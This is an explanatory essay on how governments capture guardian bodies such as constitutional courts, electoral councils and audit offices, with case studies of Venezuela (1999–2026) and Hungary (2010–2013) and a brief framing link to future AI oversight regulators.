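# The capture of constitutional courts and watchdog bodies, and how AI oversight bodies would fare

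## What guardian bodies do and how a government can take them over

A guardian body is a public institution, such as a constitutional court, election commission or audit office, that checks the people who hold power. It stands outside the ordinary chain of command, so a minister cannot order a judge to uphold a law or an auditor to approve an account. Since the late 1990s, elected governments in countries including Venezuela, Hungary, Poland, El Salvador and Tunisia have nonetheless taken control of such bodies, often by legal means. These takeovers are part of what political scientists call democratic backsliding, in which an elected government gradually weakens democratic checks. They are also relevant to the newer bodies that oversee artificial intelligence, whose members likewise depend on others to appoint them, pay them and act on their decisions.

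### What each body does

A constitutional court decides whether laws and government actions comply with the constitution, and it can usually annul those that do not. Some countries give this work to a supreme court or one of its chambers. Many such courts also settle election disputes, interpret the limits on a president's time in office, or rule on whether a political party may exist. The share of the world's constitutions that provide for constitutional review rose from 38 percent in 1951 to 83 percent by 2011, according to a count cited in *Abusive Judicial Review* (Landau and Dixon 2020).

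An election commission typically keeps the electoral roll, registers parties and candidates, organises polling, counts the ballots and declares the result. An audit office checks whether ministries spent public money lawfully and as parliament intended, and publishes what it finds. Auditors can seldom punish anyone, but their reports matter because members of parliament, prosecutors and journalists can use them.

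*Guarantor Institutions* (Khaitan, 2021) counts electoral commissions and auditors general among the "fourth branch" bodies that have multiplied in recent decades and fit none of the three traditional branches of the state.

A government has reason to want control of all these bodies. Judges can strike down its laws, election officials can make decisions that lose it an election, and auditors can expose the contracts it gave to friends. The temptation is stronger for a new government because judges' terms rarely coincide with electoral ones, so it inherits a bench that its opponents largely chose. According to *Comparative court-packing* (Kosař and Šipulová, 2023), it can wait for ordinary vacancies, which may never come during its term, or it can ignore rulings, put pressure on the sitting judges, cut the court's jurisdiction or speed up the replacement of judges.

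### What counts as capture

A guardian body is captured when those it is meant to check take control of it, while it keeps its name and at least some of its formal powers.

Politicians almost everywhere appoint sympathetic people to courts and commissions. When Anthony Kennedy retired from the US Supreme Court and Donald Trump appointed Brett Kavanaugh, the balance of the court shifted. Kosař and Šipulová do not count this as packing, because Kennedy left voluntarily and the Constitution gives the choice to the president. Their test is whether a change followed existing constitutional norms, including unwritten conventions. Under that test, whether Amy Coney Barrett's appointment shortly before the 2020 election was regular depends on whether a convention against election-year confirmations without bipartisan support really exists. The line between ordinary appointments and packing also blurs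 over time, since a party that wins enough elections will fill every seat without breaking a rule.

Shutting politicians out altogether would not help either, because a commission that nobody could question or dismiss would be dangerous. Bhat (2021), in *Governing democracy outside the law*, a study of India's election commission, notes that scholars want such bodies to be both accountable and independent, and that the balance is hard to strike.

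Regulatory capture can also be mistaken for the capture of a guardian body. It is the economists' term for a regulator that comes to serve the industry it regulates, perhaps because its staff rely on company data or hope for company jobs. The pressure on such a regulator comes from private firms, whereas the pressure on a guardian body comes from the state, often from the people who write the body's statute and budget. Khaitan also legally distinguishes his "guarantor institutions" from ordinary regulators, because the constitution entrenches both the guarantor and the norm it protects, so that everyday politics cannot easily change either. An agency that rests on an ordinary statute, as an AI regulator might, lacks that protection, and either industry or the government could capture it.

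### Five control points

A government can take over a guardian body at five places. The examples are invented.

1. Appointment. A president whose signature every new judge needs declines to sign for the candidates that the last parliament chose, and waits for her own party to choose others.
2. Removal. A parliament dismisses the chief auditor for "negligence" a month after he reports on the prime minister's road contracts.
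3. Rules on size and terms. A governing party with five allies on an eleven-member court adds four seats, fills them all and now has nine of fifteen.
4. Money and procedure. A new statute obliges judges to hear cases strictly in order of arrival, which puts the challenge to this year's election law behind three years of older files.
5. Whether others obey. The minister in charge of the official gazette never prints a ruling, and civil servants carry on as if the judges had not made it.

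### Court-packing

In American usage, "court-packing" long meant adding seats, because of Franklin Roosevelt's 1937 plan. Kosař and Šipulová collected attempts at packing from around the world and found this meaning too narrow. They define packing as a change in who sits on an existing court that departs from earlier constitutional norms ("irregular"), is brought about by the people who control the selection of judges rather than by chance ("actively-driven"), and either creates a new majority or weakens the previous one. The definition excludes vacancies that arise by luck, such as the two Roosevelt got when justices died in 1938 and 1939, after his plan had failed. It also excludes the creation of a new court, even if the motive is the same.

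The government's intent doesn't matter. A pension reform that happens to produce a new majority counts, and so does an expansion whose appointees later turn out to be independent. A government also doesn't need to win the whole court. Many courts decide cases in panels, so controlling the chamber that hears election disputes may be enough. Restricting the old majority can also be enough. In one illustration, a government has five of thirteen judges on its side and adds two seats, which gives it seven of fifteen, still a minority. But if annulling a law takes three-fifths of the bench, the other eight judges, who had exactly enough votes before the change, are now one short of the nine they need.

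The techniques fall into three strategies.

| Strategy | What happens to the bench | Techniques | Instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding | New judges join the sitting ones and dilute their votes | Raising the number of seats | Argentina, 1990: five seats became nine |
| Emptying | Fewer judges sit, permanently or for a time | Cutting seats by law; blocking the selection of new judges; forced leave; keeping a judge off cases ("benching") | Argentina, 1950: eight judges became five |
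| Swapping | Loyal judges replace sitting ones and the size stays the same | Lowering the retirement age; shortening terms or ending life tenure; vetting; abusive discipline, impeachment, prosecution or dismissal; forced resignation; a comfortable post elsewhere ("golden parachute"); filling a seat before it is due; violence | Bangladesh, 1977: retirement age cut from 65 to 62 with immediate effect |

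Adding seats is the most common method of court-packing, and Kosař and Šipulová suspect this is because it looks compatible with the rule of law. No judge loses a job, and the government can say the court needs more judges to handle its caseload. Roosevelt defended his bill on grounds of efficiency. It would have let him nominate one new justice for each sitting justice who had served ten years and stayed on past seventy, which would have given him six nominations at once. Cutting seats is harder to defend in public, and nearly every instance Kosař and Šipulová found reversed an earlier expansion.

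A lower retirement age also looks neutral, but it removes the most judges from senior courts, where judges tend to be older. The effect depends largely on whether the rule covers sitting judges. When Britain introduced a retirement age of 75 in 1959, it applied only to new judges, and the last judge with life tenure, Lord Denning, stayed until he was 83.

Kosař and Šipulová regard court-packing as dangerous whoever does it, but allow that it may be legitimate in exceptional cases, such as after a change of regime or as a proportionate response to earlier packing.

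### Packing and curbing

Court-curbing, as Landau and Dixon use the term, attacks the court as an institution and leaves its judges in place. A government can cut the court's budget, remove its jurisdiction over certain subjects, raise the number of votes needed to annul a law, dictate the order in which it hears cases, or decline to publish or carry out its rulings. Court-packing works through appointments, removals, and the rules on the court's size and judges' terms. Kosař and Šipulová use "curbing" more broadly and count packing as one kind of it.

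Curbing leaves a government with a weak court that can no longer stop it, while packing leaves it with a strong court on its side. Kosař and Šipulová add that packing works quickly and is hard to undo, since judicial independence then protects the new judges. Landau and Dixon find that some governments do both, first paralysing a hostile court and then filling it with allies. For court design, they infer that an attack that only weakens a court may do less harm than one that captures it with its powers intact.

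### Why a government would keep the court

A captured court can do things for a government that the government would struggle to do alone. Landau and Dixon call this abusive judicial review, which they define as judicial review that intentionally undermines "the minimum core of electoral democracy", meaning free and fair elections and a minimum of independent checks on whoever wins them. They deliberately set a high threshold, so a ruling that favours one party, or that many people think unjust, is not abusive unless it makes elections systematically unfair.

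The intent requirement is harder to apply, because judges can damage democracy through honest error, or give way in one case hoping to save the court for a later one. Landau and Dixon therefore look at the circumstances of a decision, such as recent irregular removals of judges, odd procedure, or a sudden departure from the court's standards of reasoning. When Nicaragua's Supreme Court lifted presidential term limits in 2009, only the judges affiliated with the president's party had received informal notice of the vote, and pro-government substitutes replaced the others. Few cases are that clear, and threats against judges usually leave no public trace.

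In the weak form, judges uphold something the government has already done. In 2015, for example, Ecuador's constitutional court let the president's side abolish presidential term limits through the easiest amendment procedure, a vote in congress alone. In the strong form, the judges do the damage themselves. Cambodia's Supreme Court dissolved the main opposition party in 2017, after a five-hour hearing in a case that the interior ministry brought. The party lost its 55 seats, and the ruling party won every seat in parliament at the election the following year.

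Abolishing a court would be simpler than capturing it, but a captured court is useful to the government. Opposition politicians, civil society groups and foreign governments tend to respect court rulings they dislike, and they would react more sharply if a president issued the same decision by decree. Regional organisations in Europe, Latin America and Africa can impose sanctions for openly unconstitutional acts, and a court judgment makes it harder to say that one has occurred. Judges can also get around obstacles that a government lacks the votes to remove, such as a term limit that only a supermajority (usually two thirds) could amend.

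The strategy has a limit, because a court can lend legitimacy only if people think it has some. Judges who never rule against the government gradually become less useful to it, so a clever government may accept an occasional defeat. Landau and Dixon even suggest that in especially precarious democracies, constitutional designers might deliberately create a weaker court, so that a government would gain less by capturing it.

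They apply much of the argument to bodies other than courts. Anti-corruption investigators can pursue only the opposition, and election officials can rig the vote they are supposed to protect. Similarly, an audit office could examine only the towns that the opposition runs.

### The standard protections

Constitution-writers rely mainly on four rules, each aimed at a particular route to control.

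Electing guardians by supermajority is meant to stop a governing party from choosing them alone. In a parliament of 200 seats, a party with 110 can pass any ordinary law, but under a two-thirds rule it needs 24 more votes to elect a judge, so it has to propose someone other parties can accept. The rule does nothing against a party that wins two thirds of the seats, and it lets a stubborn minority keep a post vacant.

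Long, staggered terms, which end in different years, are meant to prevent one government from filling all the seats at once. On a court of twelve judges with twelve-year terms, for example, one seat could fall vacant every year. A government that lasts four years would then appoint four judges, and it would not reach a majority of seven until its seventh year. Landau and Dixon report that terms on constitutional courts commonly run eight to ten years and are not renewable, so judges don't have to please whoever might reappoint them. They acknowledge that staggering only delays a takeover.

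When several bodies share the appointments, with perhaps a third each for the president, the parliament and the judiciary, winning one election should not let a party fill the whole bench. But a party that holds both the presidency and parliament still fills two thirds of it. Kosař and Šipulová also note that appointments are blocked more often when more actors take part, since any one of them can hold up the process.

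For-cause removal protection allows officials to be dismissed only for stated misconduct or neglect. It is meant to prevent dismissal for an unwelcome ruling or report. Its strength depends on who decides whether misconduct took place. If a simple majority in parliament decides, a determined government can find grounds to dismiss an official.

The country cases examine how far each rule has slowed a real government. All four rules are only as hard to change as the text that contains them. An ordinary statute sets the size of the US Supreme Court, for instance, so Congress could change it with another statute despite the justices' life tenure. Landau and Dixon recommend putting size, appointment and removal in the constitution, and making those clauses harder to amend than the rest. But the same clauses will protect captured judges from a later government that wants to restore independence.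 Rules about who sits on a court also can't secure its budget or make a minister publish its judgments.

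## Venezuela: the Supreme Tribunal, the electoral council and the comptroller, 1999 to 2026

Constitutional clauses on a court's size and membership protect it only while the constitution stays in force. Hugo Chávez became president of Venezuela in February 1999 and had a new constitution in place by the end of the year. His movement, Chavismo, later gained control of the country's highest court and, through it, the electoral council. It also controlled the audit office, which barred opposition politicians from public office.

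### A new constitution and a new court

Venezuela had held democratic elections without interruption since 1958, but by the late 1990s economic decline and repeated political crises had discredited its two main parties. The Supreme Court was discredited too, because the parties had long divided its seats between themselves, a practice Venezuelans call *cuoteo*. Chávez had campaigned on a promise to call an elected constituent assembly to write a new constitution. The 1961 constitution allowed only amendments and reforms, so the judges had to decide whether he could go ahead.

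The Supreme Court chose not to confront Chávez. *Court-packing and democratic decay* (Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri, 2023), a comparison of Venezuela and Argentina, describes how the court authorised a referendum on a constituent assembly in January 1999, before Chávez took office. The referendum was held in April, and in the July election his coalition won 124 of the assembly's 131 seats with just over 62 percent of the vote. In August the assembly intervened in Congress and the Supreme Court, and a divided court accepted this. The chief justice, Cecilia Sosa Gómez, resigned, and in October her former colleagues endorsed the assembly's broad powers. A commission of the assembly also suspended or dismissed hundreds of lower-court judges and replaced them with temporary judges.

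Voters approved the new constitution on 15 December 1999. It replaced the old fifteen-judge court with a Supreme Tribunal of Justice of twenty judges. The Tribunal works in six chambers, and its Constitutional Chamber has wide powers to review laws and government acts. The Tribunal also administers the rest of the judiciary, so whoever controls it has power over the lower courts too.

The selection rules look demanding, but they give a party that dominates the National Assembly a hand in both the shortlist and the final choice of judges. Under Article 264, judges serve a single twelve-year term. Candidates apply to a Judicial Nominations Committee, which includes members of the Assembly and draws up a shortlist. The list goes to the "Citizen Power", a council of the comptroller general, the chief prosecutor and the ombudsman, and then to the Assembly, which makes the final choice. Any citizen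 may object to a candidate.

The first twenty judges were interim appointees. Most had ties to the governing coalition, especially to Luis Miquilena, who had presided over the constituent assembly and was second only to Chávez in power within the movement. Chávez's party and some opposition parties voted for a second round of appointments in December 2000. Chávez ended up with a friendly bench, and Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri call the 1999 appointments the Tribunal's first packing. Kosař and Šipulová's definition of packing would exclude them because the court was new.

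### From the Tribunal to the electoral council

Much of that bench's loyalty to Chávez depended on Miquilena, who broke with him in early 2002. That April, military officers rose up and tried to remove the president. When the case against the generals who had led the uprising reached the full Tribunal in September, the judges refused to put them on trial. By then the Tribunal had split into a pro-government faction under its president, Iván Rincón Urdaneta, and an opposition-leaning one under Franklin Arrieche, a judge with links to Miquilena.

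The opposition meanwhile sought to remove Chávez through a recall referendum, which the 1999 constitution allows if enough voters sign a petition. The National Electoral Council would oversee the signatures and the vote. Appointing the council requires two thirds of the Assembly, and neither side had the votes, so in 2003 the Constitutional Chamber appointed it instead and gave pro-government members the majority. The two-thirds rule should have forced the parties to agree on names, but their deadlock passed the decision to judges who already sided with the government.

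The new council made it harder for the opposition to collect enough signatures. The Tribunal's Electoral Chamber, where judges sympathetic to the opposition held the majority, struck down some of the council's decisions, and the Constitutional Chamber reinstated them. The referendum was delayed until August 2004.

In October 2003, the Constitutional Chamber had also changed the conditions for removing a president by interpreting the recall as a "ratification" vote as well, so that a president would stay if more people voted to keep him than to remove him. Some scholars, including the Venezuelan constitutional lawyer Allan Brewer Carías, read the constitution as removing a president when more people vote to recall him than had voted to elect him. On that reading, Chávez should have left office, because more people voted against him in 2004 than had voted for him in 2000. He stayed under the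 Chamber's interpretation because a majority voted to keep him.

Before the referendum, while defeat was still possible, the governing majority in the Assembly passed a law expanding the Tribunal from 20 judges to 32, with seven in the Constitutional Chamber and five in each of the others. The twelve extra seats were enough to outnumber the hostile faction. The Assembly also removed Arrieche, and the Constitutional Chamber refused to stop it.

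The new judges included Velásquez Alvaray, the Chavista politician who had led the effort to enlarge the court, and Carrasquero López, until then president of the electoral council that the Tribunal had appointed the year before. Only three judges who had shown support for the opposition remained on the Tribunal, and Pedro Rondón Haaz was the only member of the Constitutional Chamber who was not a Chavista.

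A statute sets the Tribunal's size, so the Assembly could change it without amending the constitution. Writing the size into the constitution, as Landau and Dixon advise, would have prevented this, at least for a party without the votes to pass an amendment.

### A court that stopped ruling against the government

Most opposition parties boycotted the 2005 legislative elections in protest at the referendum, leaving the Assembly to Chávez's supporters. The Constitutional Chamber now usually ruled six to one for the government. It declined to make the government renew the broadcasting licence of the television station RCTV. It also sided with the government in cases over the February 2009 constitutional amendment, which let Chávez and other officials stand for re-election without limit. The chief justice said publicly that the court should "collaborate" with the regime.

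According to Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri, a 2014 study by Antonio Canova González and three co-authors found that the Tribunal had stopped ruling against the executive's interests altogether. A high rate of government victories would prove little, because independent courts also side with the state in many ordinary disputes, but a complete absence of defeats is much harder to explain by weak claims. The record still doesn't show whether judges agreed with the government or feared it. It may also understate the damage, because people with good cases stop suing when they expect to lose.

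Argentina's packed court did not go as far as Venezuela's. President Carlos Menem's enlarged Supreme Court approved his privatisations and emergency decrees during the 1990s, but it refused to let him run for a third consecutive term in 1999. Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri therefore classify Menem's packing as "policy-driven", meant to get a programme past the judges, and Chávez's as "regime-driven", meant to help replace the political system. They concede that nobody yet has explicit criteria for telling the two types apart in advance. Doing so is difficult because a leader's aims often become clear only afterwards.

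Their own Argentine evidence also points to the wording of the constitution, which expressly counted Menem's 1989–95 presidency as his first term and left his lawyers with almost nothing to argue. A witness to the judges' discussions told the two scholars that the chief justice, under heavy government pressure, offered to resign rather than rule for Menem.

Venezuela's governing party kept its hold on the Tribunal by choosing when to fill seats. Four judges retired after the 2004 appointments, and alternates did their work until 2010. That year the Assembly filled those four vacancies and five other posts, shortly before an election in which the governing party lost its qualified majority. The appointees included a former legislator and Gladys Gutiérrez, a former solicitor general who later became the Tribunal's president.

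In 2012 and 2013 the Constitutional Chamber gave legal cover to the government while Chávez was ill in Cuba, and then to the interim presidency of his successor, Nicolás Maduro. Maduro narrowly won the April 2013 election. The Constitutional Chamber took over every challenge to the result pending before the Electoral Chamber and declared them all inadmissible.

### The opposition wins the Assembly

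In December 2015 the opposition won the legislative elections. The outgoing Assembly, still controlled by the government, used its last weeks to appoint more judges before that power passed to the opposition. Three members of the Constitutional Chamber had retired three months earlier, and their seats went to Calixto Ortega, Luis Damiani and Suárez Anderson, all with strong links to the governing party. Garcia Holgado and Sánchez Urribarri call these appointments an open violation of the constitution, because voters had already elected a new legislature.

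After the new Assembly took office in January 2016, the Constitutional Chamber issued more than a hundred decisions that blocked its law-making. A 2017 ruling left the Assembly without its constitutional functions because, according to El País' *El Supremo de Venezuela se reorganiza con suplentes*, its clashes with Maduro had put it "in constitutional contempt". This was abusive judicial review in its strong form. Maduro did not need to dissolve the parliament, because its members kept their seats but could no longer pass an effective law.

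### How an auditor came to bar candidates

The comptroller general heads Venezuela's audit office and can penalise officials who mishandle public money. Under Article 105 of the comptroller's statute, the penalties include a ban on holding public office. A ban can be a reasonable punishment for an official who has stolen from the state, but it also effectively keeps that person out of elections.

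In Venezuela, political disqualification is a penalty that requires a final court judgment, according to América TeVé's *Oficialismo y exlegisladores opositores acuerdan revisar las leyes electorales en Venezuela*. But the comptroller's office, which the government has controlled since Chávez's presidency, imposed it through administrative proceedings over alleged irregularities during a politician's time as a public official. No criminal court had convicted the people it banned.

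Leopoldo López, an opposition politician, challenged the comptroller's ban on him at the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and won in 2011. That October, the captured Constitutional Chamber blocked enforcement of the judgment in Venezuela, so the ban stayed in force.

The best-known ban came twelve years later, on 30 June 2023, when the comptroller barred María Corina Machado from office for fifteen years, shortly after she announced that she would run for president in 2024. The stated reasons included her alleged part in managing Venezuelan assets abroad and her support for foreign governments' measures against the regime. Machado called the ban political and said that nobody had properly notified her of the proceedings. She still won the opposition's primary in October, and on 15 December she asked the Tribunal to review the ban. The Tribunal upheld it in January 2024.

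Bárbara César Siero, vice-president of the chamber that heard the case, has since said that she acted under duress. Semana's *Exmagistrada venezolana denuncia presiones para inhabilitar a María Corina Machado* (2026) reports a video and letter in which she said that the authorities arrested her two brothers and her sister-in-law, all military officers, on the day Machado filed her request, and that she signed because she feared for them. In an NTN24 interview, *Fui coaccionada teniendo como rehenes a mis hermanos*, she listed nine bans that she said she had approved under duress, including one on Henrique Capriles, another opposition politician. One of her brothers received a twelve-year sentence for conspiracy.

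This is one person's account, and she has reason to distance herself from the rulings. But El País, citing the anti-corruption group Transparencia Venezuela, had reported the brothers' arrest and her unexplained departure in 2024 before she went public. That report supports her account of the arrests and the timing, though it can't confirm what anyone demanded of her. If she is telling the truth, two decades of friendly appointments were not enough to secure the Tribunal's votes on the cases that mattered most.

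### The 2024 election

Machado could not stand in the July 2024 presidential election. The electoral council, which government allies controlled, proclaimed Maduro the winner. It did not publish the detailed results that its own schedule required (Caracol Radio, *El chavismo y la oposición acuerdan revisar la ley*, 2026). Those results matter because a national total can be checked only by adding up the individual tally sheets. The opposition said it had copies of the sheets and that they showed fraud.

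Maduro's victory then went to the Tribunal's Electoral Chamber, led by Caryslia Rodríguez, who was also president of the whole Tribunal. According to El País, the Chamber staged a ceremony on national television in which supposed "technicians" authenticated the official tally sheets. It declared the victory valid and disregarded the opposition's copies. A court can settle a disputed count by comparing rival records in public, but these judges vouched for records that the public had not seen. Their ruling therefore gave the result the Tribunal's backing without adding any evidence. Meanwhile, prosecutors charged large numbers of people with terrorism over the protests that followed the election.

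### Back to 20 seats, and to 32 again

On 3 January 2026 US forces attacked Venezuela and captured Maduro and his wife, Cilia Flores. The Tribunal, which had certified his re-election, then ordered that Delcy Rodríguez be sworn in as acting president. The Assembly had enlarged the Tribunal from 20 seats to 32 in 2004 and cut it back to 20 in 2022, with the same party in control both times.

In May 2026 the Assembly, where Chavismo has a large majority and the acting president's brother, Jorge Rodríguez, presides, voted unanimously to return the Supreme Tribunal to 32 judges. As in 2004, the Constitutional Chamber would have seven judges and each of the other chambers five. Swissinfo's *El Parlamento de Venezuela aprueba una reforma para aumentar los magistrados* reports that Maduro's son, a member of the Assembly, defended the bill as a way to "democratise" justice and speed up cases. The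 lawyer Alí Daniels answered that the number of judges was not the issue, since the country needed judges who dared to rule against the executive.

Ten judges also retired or resigned in the months after Maduro's capture. Several were close to Maduro and Flores, among them Edgar Gavidia, a relative of Flores, and Maikel Moreno, a former president of the Tribunal and a friend of hers. Damiani, one of the December 2015 appointees, also left. Substitutes took over, but Runrun.es' *Incorporaciones de magistrados suplentes en TSJ viola orden establecido en la ley* (2026) objected that they were not seated in the order set by law. El País saw the departures as an effort to end Maduro and Flores's influence over the courts, and reported speculation that the new judges would be more closely aligned than ever with Delcy Rodríguez.

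The governing party had twelve new seats and ten vacated ones to fill, so it could choose a majority of the enlarged Tribunal at once. Kosař and Šipulová accept that court-packing may be legitimate after a change of regime. In Venezuela the president had changed, but the party that packed the court in 2004 and 2015 still controlled the Assembly.

### A new selection committee

The plan changed in August, when the government, under pressure from the United States, opened talks with a group of opposition politicians from the Assembly elected in 2015. On 12 August the two sides agreed to replace all 32 judges, although the government had intended to replace only some of them (El Tiempo, *AN de 2015 llama a juristas y sociedad civil a participar*, 2026). Jorge Rodríguez said that the process had restarted from zero.

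The Assembly passed a law on 1 September that enlarged the Judicial Nominations Committee from 21 members to 23. Civil society representatives now outnumber legislators on it twelve to eleven. The agreement also set up a separate council of seven jurists, four of them trusted by the opposition, to check candidates' credentials, according to Infobae's *La Asamblea Nacional fijó el cronograma para avanzar con la renovación* (2026).

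Control over the outcome has shifted less than these numbers suggest. Eight of the eleven legislators belong to the governing camp, as Independent en Español's *Asamblea Nacional de Venezuela juramenta a miembros de comité de selección* reports, so they need only four of the twelve civil-society members to reach a majority. The eleven legislators also chose those twelve. They did not pick only loyalists, since one is a regional coordinator of Foro Penal, which monitors the treatment of political prisoners. The opposition is strongest on the council of jurists, but that body only advises. The committee's shortlist goes to the Citizen Power and then to the Assembly, where Chavismo can elect whom it likes from the names on it.

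The committee received 1,343 applications for the Tribunal and two other judicial posts. It scores candidates out of 100, with 28 points for academic training and publications, 19 for teaching, 38 for professional and judicial experience and 15 for an interview, according to 2001online's *Cierran postulaciones para el TSJ con 1.343 candidatos* (2026). Evaluators are supposed to consider independence of judgement, but it has no points of its own. Eleven non-governmental organisations asked the committee to publish clear criteria on party ties and warned that resigning from a party after applying proves nothing, according to Caraota Digital's *Concluye el proceso de postulaciones para renovar el Tribunal Supremo de Justicia*.

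The list of applicants gave grounds for concern. Infobae's *La mayoría de jueces del Supremo venezolano, afines al chavismo, se postulan* (2026) found that at least 16 of the 20 sitting judges, including Caryslia Rodríguez, had applied to stay. Article 264 allows a single term, but the Assembly had bent that rule before by re-electing Ortega, another of the December 2015 appointees. Three months later, the government made him its representative to the International Criminal Court.

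Diario Las Américas' *Impugnaciones y exclusiones sacuden el proceso de selección de nuevos magistrados* reports that on 2 December 2026 three organisations formally objected to the candidacies of 39 serving and former judges. They argued that 25 of the candidacies raised problems under the constitution's term limits. They also linked 14 candidates to rulings or actions they considered questionable on human rights grounds, and identified six as under individual international sanctions.

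Interviews began on 2 December. The committee had already rejected about a fifth of the applications on credentials and expected to send a shortlist to the Citizen Power around 17 December, according to Caraota Digital's *Comité de Postulaciones Judiciales iniciará entrevistas a candidatos este 2Dic* (2026). If the Assembly elects all 32 judges together, their twelve-year terms will end together in the late 2030s, and whoever controls the Assembly then could again fill the whole bench at once.

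The two other bodies have changed less. The negotiators agreed in October to review the comptroller's statute. Jorge Millán, an opposition delegate, said he would rather rewrite the article on bans than delete it, so that it specifies what a comptroller may and may not do, according to Diario Las Américas' *Delegación opositora espera ofrecer anuncios positivos sobre inhabilitaciones, según exdiputado*. A 2024 law, also under review, would still impose a sixty-year disqualification on anyone who promotes sanctions against the government. Machado remained outside the country, and her party has no seat at the talks.

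Allies of the government still make up the electoral council. The fourth round of talks ended on 23 November without an agreement on the council or a date for a presidential vote, according to NTN24's *Estos fueron los acuerdos de la Asamblea Nacional de 2015*. The next round should take up the council's renewal, once the new Tribunal is further along and before the elections expected in 2027.

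## Hungary: rules changed with a two-thirds majority, 2010 to April 2026

Hungary's constitution, unlike Venezuela's, set the number of constitutional judges at eleven and required a two-thirds vote of parliament to elect each one. A two-thirds vote could also amend the constitution, and in 2010 one party alliance won two thirds of the seats.

### Half the votes, two thirds of the seats

Fidesz is the conservative party of Viktor Orbán, who had been prime minister from 1998 to 2002. In April 2010 it ran in alliance with the small Christian Democratic People's Party, and together they won just under 53 percent of the party-list vote. The alliance took 263 of the 386 seats, five more than it needed for a two-thirds majority. At the time, 176 members were elected in single-member districts and 210 from party lists. The alliance came first in 173 of the districts because the rest of the vote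 was split between the discredited Socialists, the far-right Jobbik and a new green party, LMP. The list seats only partly offset this advantage, although the alliance received just 90 of them.

Hungary's parliament has a single chamber, and amending the constitution required a two-thirds vote but no referendum. The same majority was needed to elect constitutional judges and the president of the Supreme Court, and to pass special statutes, now called cardinal acts, on subjects such as the courts. These safeguards depended on no party reaching two thirds without its rivals.

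A coalition of Socialists and liberals had won a two-thirds majority in 1994. A year later it limited its own power by adding a clause that required four fifths of parliament to agree on the procedure for drafting a new constitution. Two thirds were enough to delete the clause, and Fidesz did so in 2010. In April 2011 parliament adopted a new constitution, the Fundamental Law, with only the governing alliance's votes.

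The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, made up of members of national parliaments, objected that a ruling party with a two-thirds majority must still seek consensus. In comments to the Venice Commission, the Council's advisory body on constitutional law, the Government of Hungary (2013) answered that the old constitution had also required a two-thirds majority for laws on about as many subjects. That is a fair point about the number of such laws, but in 2011 one alliance could write all of them without its opponents, and a later government with an ordinary majority would be unable to change them.

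### The Constitutional Court, 2010 to 2013

The Constitutional Court had annulled about two hundred statutes in its first six years, and Orbán had already governed under it. According to Petrov's *(De)judicialization of Politics in the Era of Populism* (2022), Orbán's new government first considered abolishing the Court and merging it with the Supreme Court. Some scholars Petrov cites see the Court's earlier boldness as part of the problem, because judges had taken so many decisions away from elected politicians. That might justify narrowing the Court's powers, but not letting one party choose its members.

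The government first changed how Constitutional Court judges were nominated. Under the old rule each party group in parliament sent one member to the nominating committee, so the government had to agree on names with the opposition. In June 2010 parliament made the committee's seats proportional to the size of each group, which allowed a party with two thirds of parliament to nominate and elect a judge alone (Eötvös Károly Institute, Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Hungarian Helsinki Committee, *Analysis of the Performance of Hungary’s “One-Party Elected” Constitutional Court Judges*, 2015). One of the first two judges elected under the new rule was István Stumpf, a minister in Orbán's first government.

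The next change followed a dispute over tax. In 2010 parliament imposed a 98 percent tax on certain severance payments to public officials, including payments they had already received, and amended the constitution to permit it. The amendment covered payments "contrary to good morals", and in October the Court annulled the retroactive tax, ruling that money paid under the law in force could not fall into that category. Parliament then amended the constitution again to let the tax reach back five years, passed the tax a second time, and barred the Court from reviewing budget and tax laws on most grounds. Human dignity was one of the grounds still allowed, and in May 2011 the Court used it to annul the retroactive tax again.

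The Government of Hungary called this limit on review temporary and narrow. The Court could still examine budget laws before they took effect, check whether parliament had followed the correct procedure, and protect certain fundamental rights. The limit was to end when public debt fell below half of national income, but debt stayed above that level throughout Fidesz's time in office. Even if it had fallen, the Court could have annulled laws from the restricted period only from that point on, not retroactively.

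In 2011 parliament enlarged the Court from 11 judges to 15 and elected five new ones, who took their seats on 1 September. One was István Balsai, a Fidesz member who chaired parliament's constitutional committee. He had publicly criticised judges that March for trying to influence legislation, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Baka v. Hungary* (2016).

From January 2012, constitutional judges served 12 years instead of nine, which mostly protected one party's appointees from the next government. The five judges elected in 2011 could stay until 2023, after three more general elections.

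Until the same reform, anyone could ask the Court to review a law, a right few countries have ever had. Afterwards, Hungarians could still complain about laws and judgments that affected them personally, but general challenges had to come from the government, the ombudsman or a quarter of parliament. The Socialists and LMP had together won 75 seats in 2010 and needed 97, so they could not bring a case without Jobbik.

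Parliament later gave the chief prosecutor and the president of the Supreme Court the same right to challenge laws, and the government saw no reason to presume they would abuse it. They were more likely not to use it, since both owed their posts to the governing majority. Petrov reports that officials who can challenge laws have made little use of the power.

### The Fourth Amendment

In December 2012 the Court annulled much of the Transitional Provisions, a package that parliament had attached to the Fundamental Law although many of its rules were permanent. Parliament responded on 11 March 2013 by putting most of these rules into the constitution itself through the Fourth Amendment. The amendment also added provisions on several matters on which the Court had recently ruled against the government, including parliament's power to recognise churches and the punishment of people sleeping rough.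 It barred the Court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments and repealed all the Court's rulings from before 2012.

The government argued that the Court had forced it to act by annulling the Transitional Provisions. But the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Fourth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2013) points out that the Court had left parliament to decide which rules needed re-enacting and in what kind of law.

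The government also denied that it had overridden the Court, arguing that the new provisions differed from the annulled ones. For example, councils could now ban living in public places only in designated zones and for listed reasons, and the state took on a duty to provide shelter. This argument had some effect on the Venice Commission, which corrected a translation that had made the clause on the family look narrower than it was and generally avoided saying in its final opinion that parliament "overruled" the Court.

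Hungary's government had a better argument from precedent. In an opinion on Belgium, the Venice Commission had accepted that a constitutional amendment may go against a constitutional court's ruling, and Austria's parliament had passed amendments to get round its court. The Commission replied that this is acceptable in particular cases, after careful preparation, wide debate and broad agreement, but that Hungary's parliament was doing it systematically. Austria's court had also kept the power to annul an amendment that went too far, and used it in 2001, while the Fourth Amendment took that power away from Hungary's court.

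The government said the repeal of older rulings was mainly symbolic, and the Court did continue to cite them. The Commission worried more about ordinary judges, who had relied on those rulings and no longer knew whether they still could.

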